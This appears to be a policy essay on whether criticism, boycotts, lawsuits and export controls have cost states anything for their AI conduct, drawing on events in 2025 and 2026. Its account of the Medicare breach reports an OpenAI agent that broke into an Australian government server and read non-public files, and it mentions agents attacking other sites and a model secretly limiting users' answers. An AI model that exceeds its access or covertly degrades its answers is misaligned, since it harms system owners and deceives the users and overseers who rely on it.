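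Pay is a strong reason to stay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A researcher on an H-1B visa also risks more by resigning in protest, because he generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. China can make leaving harder still. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

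### What researchers object to

In the same 2019 survey, 58 per cent of researchers strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed them working on military logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry at about the same time, and found that only around a quarter felt negatively about Pentagon-funded work. The sample was small, but the result suggests that not all AI professionals refuse to help armies.

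Researchers also worry about safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, about 70 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority, and the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. But people with these concerns can still keep building the technology, often because they think someone less careful would take their place.

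None of these surveys covered whether researchers would refuse to work in a country because of how it governs AI. Cases of collective action are better evidence, and nearly all of them began with an employer.

### From Project Maven to the letters of 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage automatically, and hired Google to help. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

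The employees won against Google, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. By May 2026, it was one of eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use on classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress.

Protests since then have had mixed results:

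| Protest | Conduct they objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in about 30 countries, 2018 | A South Korean university's weapons laboratory | The university promised not to develop autonomous weapons, and the boycott ended within days |
| Google staff, 2018 | A censored search engine for China | Google dropped the project; China's censorship continued |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | The board's dismissal of Sam Altman | Altman returned within days |
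| Google staff, 2024 | Cloud services for Israel's government | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |

The OpenAI case shows how much power researchers can have. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Such a threat would frighten any government that depended on them, but their dispute was over who should run the company. Microsoft is also American, so the United States would have kept their skills.

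The South Korean boycott comes closest to researchers pressing a foreign state, because its target, KAIST, is a public university. KAIST's president said it had never intended to build such weapons. If that is true, the promise required it to give up little.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to try to stop their companies from accepting Pentagon terms that a rival, Anthropic, had refused. The letter urged both companies to keep refusing to permit domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

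The letter dealt with a problem that often defeats a boycott by suppliers. If every company refuses, the Pentagon must accept their limits or do without, but if one accepts, it gets the contract and the others' refusal achieves nothing. A company that doesn't know what its rivals will do therefore has a reason to accept first. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the signatories said dividing the companies worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. But a company that knows its rivals will refuse is still tempted by the contract, and the Pentagon could also turn to Elon Musk's xAI.

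OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The company said the agreement kept similar limits, but its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal.

In a later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

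The letter asked the government for help and did not penalise it. The signatories had good reason to ask, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. They showed that more than 1,200 people at rival companies can act together, but not that they would stop work if Washington ignored them. Stopping would put them in conflict with employers who had supported the letter.

AI researchers may have more influence through their knowledge than through their labour. An employee who reveals that a government ignored a failed safety test gives voters, legislators and foreign officials evidence they could not get themselves. A single resignation can provide such evidence, whereas a strike needs hundreds of people who are hard to replace.

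### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can withhold more than individuals can, and Anthropic tried to withhold some uses of its model, Claude, from its own government. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

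On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon seems to have lost some time and effort, but few capabilities, because of Anthropic's refusal. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia replaced Claude without disrupting operations. He has an interest in saying so, because Claude was part of the Maven system that Palantir supplies. But the department found substitutes, and by October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's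 *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

It is also debatable whether Anthropic was penalising the government. The company refused to take part in two uses of Claude but was willing to keep supplying it for other military work, including intelligence analysis and planning. To punish a state for its AI conduct, a firm would have to withhold something unrelated to that conduct, which is harder to justify to shareholders.

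The public reacted mainly by changing apps. The day after the announcement, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because of OpenAI's deal, as Harris and Cho describe. This rewarded Anthropic and punished OpenAI, but the government lost nothing.

### How a state can hit back

Losing the contract itself hardly hurt Anthropic. In February the company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, and by May the figure had passed $47 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4 per cent of the first figure and 0.4 per cent of the second.

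The threat to its other customers was much more serious. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some defence contractors stopped using its models, while others waited to see what would happen.

Two courts then reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, made under separate laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the first, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted the department could choose its own supplier, but found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make it supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with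 fear of sabotage. His proposal also suggests that a state may try to compel a firm it can't easily replace.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing military tasks. The judges did not dispute the company's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies can use it.

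The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

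If both rulings stand, an American company can refuse some government uses of its product and survive, provided it can afford to lose the government's business. Smaller firms that sell mostly to the military could not afford that. Chinese firms have even less protection. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the technology group Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, which had planned to raise more than $34 billion.

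A government can also use export controls, or the prospect of them, as a penalty. Earlier in 2026, American officials worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that had access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. They considered controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Rep. Liccardo's office.

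### When firms refuse a foreign government

Firms have less to fear from a foreign government than from their own, and a few have acted in response to a foreign state's conduct. In 2010, after a cyberattack that targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. Chinese users turned to Baidu, a domestic rival.

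In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft employees had also protested for months against the company's work for Israel, and it had fired several of them. In this case, criticism led to a foreign state losing services it used. But Microsoft said it was enforcing its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance, and it kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

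Suppliers of chipmaking equipment could do much more damage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a country that can't buy them falls years behind. ASML has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the export. The governments were concerned with military and economic rivalry. A company in ASML's position has strong commercial reasons to sell to anyone it legally can.

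### The June cut-off

A US order in June 2026 showed foreign customers the risk of depending on American models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a state can also shut skilled foreigners out of work it needs them to do.

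Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not screen users by nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard.

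The order did not exempt allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that it applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. An opinion article, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, criticised the order for treating a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin alike. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about the dangers of relying on American models.

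The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that allies won't adopt American AI if Washington can restrict it without warning. The American government wants allies to use American AI instead of China's, so they can penalise it by refusing. This is Guzman's theory of reputation applied to trade, in which a supplier that surprises its customers has to offer them more next time. The article also assigns some blame to Anthropic, which had apologised a day before the order because Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its answers to users suspected of copying its technology.

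Customers could not punish the American government for long, because it lifted the export controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made. Allies' complaints may have helped, but the article does not credit them.

### Did customers go elsewhere?

Some customers looked for other suppliers after the order. According to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, reported "huge" interest from customers. Those enquiries may not have led to sales, and Cohere had an obvious reason to advertise them.

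European companies mostly wanted more suppliers. Siemens, Renault, the telecommunications company Orange and the software company ChapsVision told Reuters they already used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models, according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. They had started before June, so the order can't be the only reason, although Reuters says the limits on access pushed companies to diversify faster. Rising prices also gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

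An invented example shows why a customer might add a supplier instead of leaving. A firm would lose €10 million if its American model disappeared for three weeks. A backup costs €0.3 million a year and would reduce that loss to €2 million. Leaving American models altogether would cost €4 million a year in worse results. The expected yearly cost of each choice is its fixed cost plus the chance of a cut-off times the loss:

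| Choice | If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the American model | €0.5 million | €5 million |
| Keep it and pay for a backup | €0.4 million | €1.3 million |
| Leave American models | €4 million | €4 million |

The backup is the cheapest choice in both columns, so even a customer that has lost most of its trust in Washington keeps paying an American company. That would change if the alternatives improved enough to make leaving cheap.

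European open models still lagged at the time of the cut-off. The head of the French cloud company OVHcloud told Reuters that they were "not impressive" and that Chinese companies now led in models that customers can run on their own computers. Nobody else can switch off a model that is already on a customer's machines. If customers move towards such models, the United States would lose influence and China would gain some, but any government would also find it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

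Governments were slower to move than companies. The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies, but this isn't evidence that they left Anthropic. ChapsVision has won government contracts in France and Germany to replace Palantir, a different American company. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes European leaders calling for Europe to develop its own frontier models, which would take years and a lot of money.

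*Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Austria sought to bring the supplier closer by urging the EU to look into hosting Anthropic. The dispute did not stop security cooperation either. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that ten days after the order, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain signed a joint statement with their American counterpart, warning of AI-assisted attacks and advising companies to use AI in their defences.

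These customers objected because the United States had withheld a powerful model, on what it said were security grounds. Nobody threatened to stop buying because it had allowed the model's release. Pressure from customers may make a government more reluctant to recall a model, even when that is the careful choice. Customers would have a reason to press for more caution if the danger reached them directly, for example if a badly tested model leaked a bank's records or let hackers into a hospital.

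## Has criticism of a state's AI conduct cost it anything so far?

Critics of frontier AI, unlike the customers who complained about the June cut-off, mostly worry that governments withhold too little. They have had several occasions to say so since early 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign a summit statement in Paris, an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the US government responded to similar incidents over the summer without imposing binding rules.

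### The refusal to sign in Paris

About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security sufficiently, and denied that it was following the American lead.

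Campaigners and researchers criticised the refusals more openly than other governments did. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that Britain risked undercutting its credibility as a leader in safe AI. British newspapers reported the warnings, so voters could have read them. But the government had declined to make a promise rather than broken one, which in Brewster's terms can damage a state's standing without making its word less reliable.

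Guzman's theory suggests that Britain had more reputation to lose than the United States. The American refusal was unsurprising, because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety three weeks earlier. Britain had hosted the first of these summits in 2023 and presented itself as a leader in the field.

Neither the United States nor Britain suffered a clear loss. In September 2025 the two countries signed a technology agreement during Trump's state visit to Britain, and American companies promised to invest about £31 billion there. The British government probably valued Washington's goodwill more than the approval of the countries that had signed.

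The United States did endorse the statement from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This is weak evidence that criticism worked, because that statement was also voluntary and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, again rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is a better test of foreign criticism because it had an identifiable victim and attracted far more attention. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the site's server, where it read non-public files and wrote a small test file. Investigators found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

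OpenAI and the government both took time to react. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing old test and training runs |
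| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Government staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the site |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard about it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public |

OpenAI had therefore known for at least 29 days before it wrote, and the government needed another 14 to tell Australians.

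Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He called the delay and the use of a public inbox unacceptable, and set up a taskforce to review the incident. He also said there would "obviously be legal consequences", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

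The criticism reached the Australian public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the breach dominated headlines in a country where people prize Medicare. Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in and began with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims of a breach immediately, even with partial information. The company was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. He supported making such reports compulsory.

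Some of these changes might have happened anyway. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' past behaviour because a group of them had attacked Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July. The promise of immediate notification is the change most likely to have resulted from Australian anger, since it addresses Albanese's complaint.

On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations, but did not publish its findings. It plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, independent evaluation of the most capable models, and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models misbehave, but the taskforce recommended only that the government "consider mandatory,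 time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no existing law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By November, Albanese was calling the hack minor. If parliament passes the proposed law, the legal consequences he had promised would apply to the next company that has such an incident.

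The breach doesn't fully explain the planned rules either, because Australia was already preparing AI standards and its parliament had set up a committee on AI. Information Age describes the incident as a further reason for legislation planned for 2027.

The committee has since proposed going further. Its final report makes 46 recommendations and calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI developers' systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A company that trains its models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. The network would then help enforce a national law, which it never did through its joint testing exercises.

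### Did anyone blame Washington?

Albanese criticised OpenAI, but he does not appear to have blamed the US government for letting the company test an agent so carelessly, although he had an opportunity. He had known about the breach since the weekend, and he met Trump at a dinner in New York the night before he announced it. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes a warm conversation, after which Albanese posted a selfie of the two men. MyJoyOnline reports that he would not say whether he had raised the breach with Trump, so any criticism he made there was not public.

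Australia and the United States openly disagreed about AI that week. Australia and more than 20 other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa, had just issued a joint statement that AI must remain under human control. Trump then told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Asked about this, Albanese said Australia had put forward a strong position and would "wait and see" what came of Trump's meeting with President Xi, according to AAP's *'Wait and see'*. The disagreement was about future rules, and Albanese's response was much milder than his comments on OpenAI.

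Other reactions to the year's incidents followed the same pattern. On 28 September the research group Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of its national library and archives. Canada replied that it saw no sign of a compromise, and OpenAI contacted the officials reviewing the matter, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had behaved in an "unacceptably dangerous manner", but he too was referring to agents from leading companies, according to UA.News's *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

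It had also become harder to blame the United States, because American agencies were among the targets. The day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. Some Australian reports called this hacking. The Associated Press timeline gives a more careful account, in which OpenAI reported access to public information and no security compromise, while Transluce found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain why this kept happening, and he repeated his call for an international response (The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026)).

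Australia had practical reasons not to accuse the United States. It relies on its ally for defence and wants American AI investment. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). AAP reports that Washington had also attacked Australia's planned social media rules as censorship that was unfair to American companies, so another dispute over technology might have harmed Australia.

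Australia could also get much of what it wanted without Washington's help. It has little to withhold from the American government, but it can make evaluation and reporting a condition of doing business in Australia, and OpenAI wants to keep doing business there. Companies might leave a smaller market rather than comply. This approach would also protect Australia less than American regulation would, because an AI agent can reach an Australian website from the computers of a company that sells nothing in Australia.

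The breach led OpenAI to apologise and adopt some new procedures, and it may lead to stricter rules for the company. It is hard to find any harm to the US government. People abroad are unlikely to hold Washington responsible for a company's failure when the prime minister of the affected country does not.

### American policy after the summer

In mid-September, Trump phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and said of the fear that AI would take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that "we have to be careful", but that this did not mean stopping an industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

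On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force.

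The task force met in November to discuss how AI developers should report safety incidents, and how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. The administration has not announced any reporting requirements.

Trump's position therefore moved a little in two weeks, from calling the danger a hoax to asking companies to guard against it. Albanese's announcement came five days before the accord, which might suggest that foreign criticism helped. But there was a lot of pressure at home in the same weeks:

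- **The companies.** The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, and a voluntary accord suited them better than rules they had not helped to write.
- **The incidents.** American companies and government websites were among the targets, so officials had reason to act even if no foreigner had complained.
- **Politics.** Midterm elections were five weeks away, and IBTimes UK cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly.

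Pressure at home has continued. On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton that AI-enabled cyber threats were outpacing the country's defences.

The policy's content also helps show whether its causes were domestic or foreign. Foreign governments' most specific complaint was that an American company took months to notify a victim abroad. If that complaint had shaped American policy, we would expect a duty to warn foreign governments promptly. The administration has announced no such duty, and the organisations the task force wants to hear from are American. The nearest thing is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on, but China had not shamed the United States and is a rival that could do it serious harm.

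American policy somewhat resembles Australian policy. Both governments want developers to report incidents, and both have considered shielding those who do from legal consequences. American officials may have borrowed from Australia, but a government that needs information from companies has an obvious reason to promise not to punish them for providing it. Domestic pressure better explains what the United States has done so far, though only the officials involved know what foreign governments said to them in private.

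### When the gain exceeds the penalty

Criticism did most of these governments little harm because hardly anyone criticised them directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a more fundamental difficulty: a government might expect to gain so much from powerful AI that even severe criticism would not matter.

They consider a future in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way over every other country indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before this happened. To prevent such an attack, the United States could publicly promise never to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the rival would have to decide whether to believe the promise.

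In their model, breaking the promise brings an aggressive government a gain V but costs it m in lost support at home and abroad. Keeping the promise brings it 0. It therefore keeps its word only if:

V − m ≤ 0, or in other words m ≥ V

The values below are invented.

| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise (V) | Cost of breaking it (m) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary advantage | 15 | 20 | −5, so the government keeps its word |
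| A decisive advantage | 100 | 20 | +80, so it breaks its word |
| A decisive advantage, and audiences that no longer matter much | 100 | 4 | +96, so it breaks its word |

A penalty of 20 is enough in the first case. In the second it would have to be five times as large.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why the penalty might also shrink, as in the last row. American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if breaking it seems to benefit the United States. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated all the others might no longer need their cooperation.

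The rival also learns little from the promise. In the basic version of the model, an aggressive government makes the same promise as a peaceful one, because it wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has the power.

Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI can provide a decisive advantage. They think the cost of breaking a promise is "unlikely to be zero", since ruling as a hated tyrant may be much less attractive than growing rich as an admired leader. They think this cost is probably too small to make a promise believable by itself, but could help alongside other measures, such as placing valuable assets with a third party and forfeiting them if the promise is broken. That measure would not depend on voters or foreign goodwill.

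They also point out that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose it would lose 100 if the United States used its advantage against it, and 30 if it attacked first. It does better to wait as long as:

chance that the advantage is used against it × 100 < 30

In this example, again with invented numbers, the rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 75 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, so the rival attacks. If a public promise that the rival only half believes reduces just the last figure, from 60 to 45 per cent, the overall chance falls to 27 per cent, which is low enough for the rival to wait and for war to be avoided.

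Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make a state's assurances credible. This suggests that voters sometimes care about promises made to foreigners. But a survey can only measure how people react to a broken promise today. It can't show that their reaction would outweigh a gain as large as world dominance, or that a government that had achieved dominance would still face them at an election.

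The argument also applies less to most of the AI conduct that foreigners criticise now. If a government lets a company skip a safety test, its country gains perhaps a few months' lead, and a modest loss of votes or trade could outweigh that. A government convinced that those months will decide which country becomes dominant would be an exception, because it would count dominance as part of the gain.
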